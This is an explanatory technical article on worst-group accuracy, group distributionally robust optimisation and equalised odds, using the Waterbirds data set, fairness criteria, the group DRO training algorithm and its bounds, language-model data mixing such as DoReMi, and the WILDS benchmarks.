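# Worst-Group Accuracy, Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation and Equalised Odds

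## Spurious correlations, groups and two ways to score a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Its usual score is average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on a small part of the data, so researchers in two fields have proposed other scores. Those who study robustness (how well a model performs when its data change) mostly use worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of several groups of examples. Those who study fairness often use equalised odds, which requires a classifier to make each kind of mistake at the same rate for, say, women and men. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a classifier to perform well on the worst group.

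### A bird classifier and its errors

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. They had pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that, in the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Their ICLR 2020 slides break down the network's test error by bird and background. The training counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

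| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set | Test error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 0.05 | 0.011 |

The last column adds up to 0.027, the average error, which the slides give as 0.03. The worst-group error is 0.40, so the network misclassifies about four in ten waterbirds over land as landbirds.

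The average error depends heavily on how the groups are weighted. The test set has as many birds of each kind over land as over water, so a plain average over test images would give an error much higher than 0.027. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which estimates how the network would perform on new data with the same mix of groups. If all four groups counted equally, the same network's average error would be 0.17.

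With the training weights, the worst group has little effect on the average error. Removing every mistake on waterbirds over land would lower the average error from 0.027 to 0.022. Halving the 5% error on waterbirds over water would lower it by slightly more. A rule that used only the background would misclassify every image in the two small groups, but its average error would be only 5% because those groups contain 240 of the 4,795 training images.

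### Standard training, spurious attributes and groups

The network in the table is a product of standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a loss, which is larger when the model's prediction fits the label worse. Every example has weight $1/n$, so the 56 waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of the objective. Nothing in the formula refers to backgrounds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained this way will tend to rely on the background if it is easier to learn than the shape of the bird.

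The background is a spurious attribute, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Ye and colleagues define such an attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which can only refer to the world beyond the training set, because within it the background predicts the label very well. Waterbirds make up 23% of the images overall and 85% of those with a water background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so relying on the feature can improve performance as long as the test data come from the training distribution. The bird network's use of the background is therefore consistent with ERM, since it helps reduce the loss that ERM minimises.

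Outside constructed data sets, these correlations often come from how people collected the data. Ye and colleagues mention networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens, which differed between hospitals and had no bearing on the disease. The correlations can also arise by chance in a small sample, or because one kind of example outnumbers the rest.

A group is a subset of the data. In this literature it is usually the set of examples that share one label $y$ and one value of the attribute $a$, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, define worst-group error as the highest error rate over the groups. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that, or

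$$\min_{g}\ \Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid g), \qquad g = (y, a)$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\hat Y$ the prediction. For the bird classifier it is 0.60.

The minimum matters in practice because it limits how far accuracy can fall when the proportions of the groups change (a subpopulation shift). Average accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is never below the lowest of them. If the classifier is used somewhere with far more waterbirds over land, its accuracy there might fall well below 97%, but it will not fall below 60%. This guarantee assumes that the images within each group stay of the same kind. Accuracy could still fall below 60% in a forest unlike any in the data.

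### Fairness criteria

In fairness research the attribute is typically a protected characteristic such as gender or race, which can also be a spurious attribute. In another task from the slides by Sagawa and colleagues, a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities uses gender as a cue and labels a blond man dark-haired.

The label $Y$ is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), $\hat Y$ is the classifier's prediction, and $A$ is the attribute. Among examples with $A = a$, the true positive rate is $\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a)$, the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. The false positive rate is $\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0, A = a)$, the share of actual negatives that it labels positive.

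Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires both rates to be the same for every value of the attribute:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

In other words, once the true label is known, the attribute gives no further information about the prediction. The bird classifier does not meet this condition, because it recognises 95% of waterbirds over water but only 60% of those over land.

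Hardt and colleagues offered equalised odds as a replacement for an older criterion. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive label equally often for every value of the attribute, whatever the true labels are:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

They had two objections to demographic parity, both from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one population and unqualified ones from another, so long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill intent when the lender has little data on the second population. The second is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the label and the attribute are correlated, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. In the bird data, for example, a classifier that made no mistakes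 on the training images would predict "waterbird" for 85% of the water backgrounds and under 2% of the land ones, which violates demographic parity.

A third criterion, minimax fairness, drops the demand for equality. It asks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{k}\ \epsilon_k(h)$$

where $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on group $k$. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, credit the idea to Martinez and colleagues and give algorithms for it. Their complaint about equal error rates is that reaching them may mean raising the error on people who are easy to predict, without lowering it for anyone else. They give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where most of the families concerned are disadvantaged already and nobody gains from a worse prediction for some of them.

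Minimax fairness and worst-group accuracy agree on which model is best if they use the same groups and the error is the share of examples misclassified. But the groups usually differ, because fairness researchers tend to form them from the attribute alone, putting all women in one group whatever their label. This can change the worst error a lot. With the training proportions, the bird classifier's error is 0.07 over all water backgrounds and 0.01 over all land backgrounds, so its worst error over these two groups is 0.07, compared with 0.40 over the four groups in the table.

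All of these criteria use only the true label, the attribute and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore the input's other features and how the model works internally. Worst-group accuracy is also oblivious. Low accuracy on waterbirds over land could mean that the network relies on backgrounds, but it could also mean that the 56 training birds in that group were unusually hard to recognise.

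### How the two lines of work met

Group DRO comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible test distributions. The set is hard to choose. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied a popular choice, all distributions within a certain distance of the training data, and found that it achieves very little for classification. Distributions in such a set can weight each example separately. When an answer is simply right or wrong, the worst-case distribution puts more weight on the examples the model gets wrong, and the worst-case error depends only on how many there are. The model with the lowest worst-case error is therefore also the one with the lowest ordinary error (unless the set is so wide that the worst-case error reaches 100%), and ERM already minimises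 ordinary error.

Their remedy was to let the weights vary only between groups that the user supplies. The simplest choice is to treat each class as a group, which protects against label shift, a change in how common each class is. On the standard "adult" data set, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a worst-case error under label shift of 30.4%. Training against arbitrary reweighting left the worst-case error at 30.4%, but training against reweighting of the classes lowered it to 19.1% and raised the ordinary error to 18.7%.

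The groups are not always known, however. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered services such as speech recognition, where a company may have no record of which users belong to a minority. They still wanted to keep the loss of the worst-served group low, and linked this aim to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The gap between groups can also grow over time, because users whom the system serves badly leave, and the next model has less data from their group and serves the remaining members worse. In a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy, repeated training with ERM left almost no data from one group after 500 rounds.

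Without group labels, Hashimoto and colleagues had to go back to a set of all distributions within a certain distance of the data. They proved that if the set has a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, the worst-case loss over it is an upper limit on the loss of any group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. The radius is 81 for a group that is a tenth of the data, and above 7,000 for one as rare as the waterbirds over land. The guarantee holds, but for small groups it requires protection against an enormous range of distributions, most of which will never occur. The theorem of Hu and colleagues also applies to sets of this type when the measure is plain classification error. The method did improve satisfaction among minority-group users in a text autocomplete task.

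Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, who both worked on that study, later contributed to *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), which trained language models on text grouped by topic. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Automatically sorting the mixed training sentences into topics and training for the worst mixture of topics lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

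Oren and colleagues also ran into a problem that any worst-group method can have. Some topics are harder to predict than others for every model, so training with an ordinary loss concentrated almost entirely on the hard ones, such as long news stories, even where the model could improve only slightly. They therefore measured the loss on each topic relative to an estimate of how predictable that topic is.

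Sagawa and colleagues, again including Hashimoto and Liang, applied the method to spurious correlations in 2019. They formed the groups from pairs of label and attribute, as in the bird table, and trained the network to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses. Their method needs each example's group only during training. The procedure of Hardt and colleagues instead adjusts the outputs of a trained classifier, so it needs the attribute of each new case. The bird images are still in use, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) tests its method on the same 4,795 training images.

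Sagawa and colleagues warn that a model that fails on some groups may be inequitable and may rely on a spurious correlation. Group DRO minimises the largest loss among the groups, while equalised odds requires error rates to be equal across groups. Does training that raises the worst group's accuracy also make the error rates equal?

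## The group DRO objective and how it is optimised

The answer depends on what exactly group DRO minimises, and on how close its training algorithm gets to the minimum. In its general form, distributionally robust optimisation minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

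If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ERM.

### Why group DRO uses mixtures of groups

The distance-based sets that Hu and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues studied are divergence balls. Sagawa and colleagues note that a very small ball acts much like ordinary regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting noise, while a large one can make a model needlessly pessimistic. In the bird data, a large ball would include a distribution almost entirely of the blurriest and worst-labelled photographs. No model does well on those, so training for them mostly reduces accuracy on other photographs. But a small ball leaves out rare groups, as the radii that Hashimoto and colleagues calculated show.

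Group DRO adopts the remedy of Hu and colleagues and lets only the proportions of the groups change. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, and there are $m$ groups, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \ :\ q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

For the bird data, this set includes a distribution in which every photograph shows a waterbird over land, but not one in which the waterbirds over land are all blurred. The set therefore allows the proportions of the groups to change greatly while the distribution of photographs within each group stays fixed.

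This choice also makes the worst case easy to find. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. The expected loss under a mixture is then $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. So

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;=\; \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

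The bird classifier's test errors can stand in for losses. An equal mixture of the two worst groups gives 0.305, and waterbirds over land alone give 0.40. There are infinitely many mixtures, but checking the four group errors is enough to find the maximum, because the possible weight vectors form a simplex with one vertex for each group, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a vertex.

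If two groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of those two groups has that same loss. Ties are common at the solution because changes that lower the worst group's loss often raise another group's loss until the two are equal.

In practice the expectations become averages over the training examples, with $n_g$ of them in group $g$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

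A group's size affects only how precisely its average loss is estimated. The 56 waterbirds over land determine the objective if their average loss is the highest.

### The training algorithm

Following the maximum directly is awkward. A program would have to compute every group's average loss before each step, and the worst group may change from one step to the next. The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps the group weights as variables and changes them gradually. It works on the equivalent problem

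$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

which is a two-player game: one player changes $\theta$ to lower the sum, and the other changes $q$ to raise it. The weights normally start out equal, and each step goes as follows.

1. Draw one of the $m$ groups uniformly at random, then draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
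3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss on that example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The second and third steps are an exponentiated-gradient update, and the last is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with an extra factor. In practice, training uses small batches and momentum. It takes less than 5% longer than standard training because most of the time is spent computing the losses and gradients.

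The weight update is easier to follow in a full-batch version that uses every group's average loss at once. Suppose there are four groups with equal weights and the step size is 1.

| Group | Weight before | Average loss | exp(loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after ten updates at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.105 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 2.460 | 0.40 | 0.993 |
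| C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.492 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.051 | 0.17 | under 0.001 |

The exponentials add up to 6.108, and dividing each by that sum gives the new weights. The weighted loss rises from 0.36 to 0.49, towards the maximum of 0.90. The next parameter step gives group B's gradient more than twice the weight of group A's. If the losses never changed, nearly all the weight would be on B after ten updates, close to the corner of the simplex given by the vertex argument. In real training the parameters change too, so B's loss should fall before that happens. The step size controls how fast the weights change. At 0.01, one update would raise B's weight only from 0.25 to 0.251.

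Each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of the step size times the group's total loss so far. A group with high loss early in training therefore keeps a high weight for some time after its loss has fallen.

In the one-example version, drawing a group raises its weight, even if its loss is low. Drawing group D first would raise its weight from 0.25 to 0.26, while drawing B first would raise B's weight to 0.45. High-loss groups gain weight over many draws only because the program draws all groups equally often. If it drew examples in proportion to group size, a large, easy group could gain weight because it was drawn more often.

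### What the convergence bound covers

How close does this procedure get to the best possible worst-group loss? Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps, minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters achieve. Sagawa and colleagues applied a general result on such games by Nemirovski and colleagues and obtained

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}$$

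The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and that it lies between zero and $B_\ell$. The loss must also be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant $B_\nabla$. The parameters must come from a convex set and have Euclidean norm at most $B_\Theta$.

The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, an expected error of 0.1 would need about 153,000 steps. If the examples come from a fixed training set, the bound applies to the worst-group loss on that set, and loss on new data can be higher.

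The factor $m$ makes the bound loose when there are many groups. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces this factor to the first step of the algorithm, which uses a single group to represent all $m$. An unbiased estimate must therefore multiply that group's loss and gradient by $m$, which makes the estimates very noisy. Under the original analysis, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ examples.

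Drawing one example from every group at each step reduces this to $m \log m / \epsilon^2$, close to the proven minimum of order $m / \epsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues' second method achieves the same reduction with only one example per step. It chooses the group according to the current weights $q$, then updates $q$ with an algorithm for multi-armed bandits (problems in which a player sees only the payoff of the option they tried). Going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the original requirement by 768 and the reduced one by 48.

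Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, needed fewer samples than the general minimum by assuming that, whatever the parameters, at most $\beta$ groups have losses clearly above all the rest. An algorithm can then draw most of its samples from those groups, and $\beta$ replaces $m$ in the main term. In their experiments the condition held near the best solution, though the theory requires it for all parameter values.

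Neural networks do not meet the assumptions behind these bounds, because their loss is not convex in the parameters and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm still behaved well on networks in their experiments.

Theory is still far from providing a guarantee for deep networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a single neuron with squared loss and an activation function such as ReLU, provided the inputs are well spread out. Under the mixture of groups that is worst for the best possible neuron, the learned neuron's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. Earlier hardness results rule out a much stronger guarantee, even with a single group, if the labels can contain arbitrary errors.

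### Could fixed weights do the same?

Group DRO changes its group weights throughout training. Importance weighting is a simpler method that gives each group a fixed weight and minimises the weighted loss. If the loss is convex, there is a set of fixed weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss.

Consider a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups, with losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. The first group makes up 90% of the training data.

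| Training objective | Best $\theta$ | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Because the small group's loss is steeper here, equal weights help it so much that the large group becomes the worst group. The right weights are 2/3 for the large group and 1/3 for the small one, which can't be worked out from the group sizes alone.

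Sagawa and colleagues prove the general result with a standard minimax argument. It requires a continuous, convex loss, and the parameter space and uncertainty set must both be convex and compact (here, closed and bounded). Under these conditions, swapping the minimum and maximum doesn't change the value of the game, so there is a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving. Therefore $\theta^*$ minimises the loss under $Q^*$, which is a fixed weighting of the groups.

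This can fail without convexity. Their counterexample has two equally likely data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but for any fixed weights the minimiser is one of two other parameter values, both with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

For example, each of two points could have a loss of 0 at its own preferred parameter value and 1 at the other's, while a compromise value gives a loss of 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.5 at either preferred value and 0.6 at the compromise. Unequal weights reduce the weighted loss further at one of the preferred values, so minimising a weighted average never selects the compromise, even though its worst-case loss is 0.6 rather than 1.

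The counterexample shows that suitable weights may not exist, but not how often this happens with neural networks. Even in the convex case, the right weights depend on the group DRO solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. People who use fixed weights usually use the inverse of each group's size instead, which came close to group DRO on two image tasks but did much worse on a language task.

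### Later changes to the optimiser

Several later methods put less emphasis on the single highest group loss, partly because a group with very noisy labels can have the highest loss whatever the model does, and group DRO then gives the other groups too little weight. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses. For the four losses in the earlier example and $k = 2$, the objective would be 0.65, and groups B and C would both affect training. For groups with different numbers of available examples, they also propose a weighted version that converges faster on the larger groups.

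Another approach is to penalise weights that are far from uniform. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026), the inner player maximises

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g}\Big(q_g - \frac{1}{m}\Big)^2$$

With no penalty ($\eta = 0$) this is group DRO, and as $\eta$ grows it approaches equal weighting. For the four losses above, any $\eta$ up to 0.5 leaves all the weight on group B, while $\eta = 10$ gives weights of about 0.22, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22.

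Researchers usually choose $\eta$ by training a separate model for each candidate value. Shen and colleagues instead learn $\eta$ during training, by minimising the worst-group loss on separate validation data. The inner problem trains only the network's last linear layer, which keeps the problem convex. A second version also protects against changes within a group, such as a forest unlike any in the training photographs. It trains on the worst small disturbance of each example's internal representation and learns a separate disturbance size for each group.

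### Uses in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on text from many sources must decide how much of each to use. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) treats the sources, or domains, as groups and uses group DRO to choose the proportions.

DoReMi first trains a small reference model in the standard way, then trains a second small model, the proxy, with the group DRO algorithm. The loss for each domain is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the proxy predicts the text than the reference model does. Oren and colleagues had corrected for hard text in a similar way. The weight update requires losses that are never negative, so DoReMi replaces any negative excess loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) with zero. After each update, it also mixes a tiny share of uniform weights into the domain weights.

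Finally, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy and use its group weights, averaged over all training steps, as the sampling proportions for a much larger model, which they train normally. The group weights therefore stay fixed while the large model trains, and because the model's loss is not convex, there is no guarantee that it minimises the worst excess loss.

The method still worked well in practice. On The Pile, a collection of 22 text domains, it used proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters to choose the domain proportions for training a model with 8 billion. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default proportions. The model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the default proportions gave after 200,000, and choosing the proportions took 8% as much computation as training the large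 model.

The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, and that of arXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. Perplexity improved in every domain, even those that lost weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so moving weight to the domains in between can help in all of them.

Some of their other results make the weights look less definitive. With a billion-parameter proxy, a different web collection had the largest increase in weight, so the best proportions depend on the proxy as well as on the data. On a second data set with eight domains, one round of DoReMi did about as well as uniform weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights for the reference model, performed as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

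Later work on data mixing often responds to weaknesses in DoReMi. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can oscillate when a model sees each text only once, because the loss on any one batch is noisy. The weights may not settle until the model has processed a large part of the training data. *Chameleon* (2025) avoids the minimax game and computes the weights from a small model's internal representations of the text. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes methods that fit a regression to the results of different mixtures and pick the mixture with the best predicted score. It also stresses that how the domains are defined matters.

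Other researchers have kept the min-max game but changed the update rule. Cao and colleagues' version penalises uneven weights and extrapolates from the last two weight vectors, so that the model responds to where the weights are heading. They tested it in the continued training of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they call a preliminary exploration.

Group DRO has also been applied to the stage at which developers adjust a model to people's preferences. The data are pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference model. If most of the people come from one group, the average loss mainly reflects that group's preferences.

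Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest loss of any group of people. Their algorithm is almost the same as the one for images, except that it draws groups in proportion to their size and corrects for this by dividing each group's loss by its share of the data. A group that supplies a tenth of the data is drawn a tenth of the time, and its loss is multiplied by ten.

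On survey data about opinions in different countries, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the differences between groups. However, Ramesh and colleagues include the person's group in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently, whereas the bird classifier doesn't receive the group as an input and has to use one rule for all groups. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that minimising the worst loss may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they test a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

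Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent application in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. They grouped the problems by difficulty, measured by the model's recent success rate, and updated the groups as the model improved. One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. A separate version allows more attempts at some problems and fewer at others, with the average number fixed.

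They tested both versions on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. Compared with a standard method, the first version improved this score by 9% to 13% in relative terms, and the second by 9% to 11%. These are gains in overall accuracy, so they don't show how much the model improved on the hardest problems. The groups also change during training, because a problem can leave the worst group once the model learns to solve it, whereas an image of a waterbird on a land background always stays in the same group.

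## The benchmarks and what their scores measure

Most studies of group DRO and competing methods report worst-group accuracy on the same four data sets. Sagawa and colleagues prepared Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in 2019. The fourth, CivilComments-WILDS, comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020).

| Data set | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
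| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds over land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Toxic or not | Mention of any of eight identities | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention "other religions" (520 in the test set) |

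The correlation in MultiNLI arose because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. The official test set is accessible only through online leaderboards, which don't give a score for each group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data and split them again, with 50% for training instead of the usual 90%. This leaves more examples of the rare groups for testing, but the scores aren't comparable with ordinary MultiNLI scores.

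CivilComments-WILDS has about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and majority votes decided whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White. These labels describe the people mentioned, not the commenter. A classifier may learn to associate such mentions with toxicity and then flag harmless comments that contain them.

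Eight identities and two labels make sixteen evaluation groups. Unlike the groups in the other data sets, these overlap, because a comment can mention several identities. A comment that mentions none is in no group. Koh and colleagues split each identity by label because a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities even if its errors were mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic for one and toxic comments missed for the other.

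### How to build and average Waterbirds

Waterbirds is built from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with a species label and a pixel-level outline for each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, either a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

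Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's 5,794-image test set but placed half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds over land, and the rest over water. With the training proportions, only about 68 test images would have shown waterbirds over land, and an accuracy of 90% on 68 images has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The balanced test set has roughly 650 such images, which reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points. They could balance the test set only because they composed the images themselves, and they had no similar way to add photographs of blond men to CelebA.

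The balanced test set makes "average accuracy" ambiguous. With the usual training weights, the bird classifier has an average accuracy of 97%. A plain average over the test images would be about 87% if waterbirds are as common there as in training. Equal weights for the four groups give 83%, a score that some researchers call adjusted accuracy. A model with a reported average of 87% may therefore be worse than one with 85%, if only the first score uses training weights.

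The validation images, which researchers use to choose training settings, are balanced too. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data, making it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds results may therefore be somewhat optimistic. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that a poor choice of settings, even within a sensible range, could reduce worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points.

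A model can do well on a balanced test set without balanced training data. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model with two equally informative features, one that always matches the label and one that may not. They calculated the adjusted accuracy of the best linear classifier for many mixes of the four groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%, and some of those were far from balanced.

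### WILDS and its baseline table

Robustness to an artificial shift, such as a pasted background, may not carry over to real ones. Koh and colleagues therefore collected ten data sets from real applications and kept only those on which standard models lost a substantial amount of performance under the shift. Each example belongs to a domain $d$, such as a hospital, a camera or a region, and the training and test data are mixtures of the domains' distributions $P_d$:

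$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. In domain generalisation, the test domains don't appear in the training data. For instance, a model might learn to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and then have to find them in slides from another. Four of the data sets combine subpopulation shift with domain generalisation.

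The paper, published at a conference in 2021, includes this comparison of ERM and group DRO. The measure differs by row, but higher is always better. PovertyMap's scores are correlations and the rest are percentages.

| Data set | Task | Shift | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs from automatic cameras | Domain generalisation | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue slides | Domain generalisation | 70.3 | 68.4 |
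| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | Domain generalisation | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biochemical properties of molecules | Domain generalisation | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field images | Domain generalisation | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Subpopulation shift | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Both | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth in satellite images | Both | 0.45 | 0.39 |
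| Amazon | Star ratings from reviews | Both | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code completion | Both | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments. It was clearly worse on iWildCam, but some of the other differences are small. On Camelyon17, for example, the gap between the two methods is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either one.

Most of this is explained by group DRO's uncertainty set, which contains only mixtures of the training domains. Pictures from a new camera, with its own lighting, angle and vegetation, fall outside that set, so training for the worst of the old cameras gives no guarantee about the new one. It may also do harm if the worst camera's pictures are simply hard to classify, because the model then learns less from the others. In CivilComments, the only data set with a pure subpopulation shift, the worst group is a small minority to which group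 DRO can give more weight.

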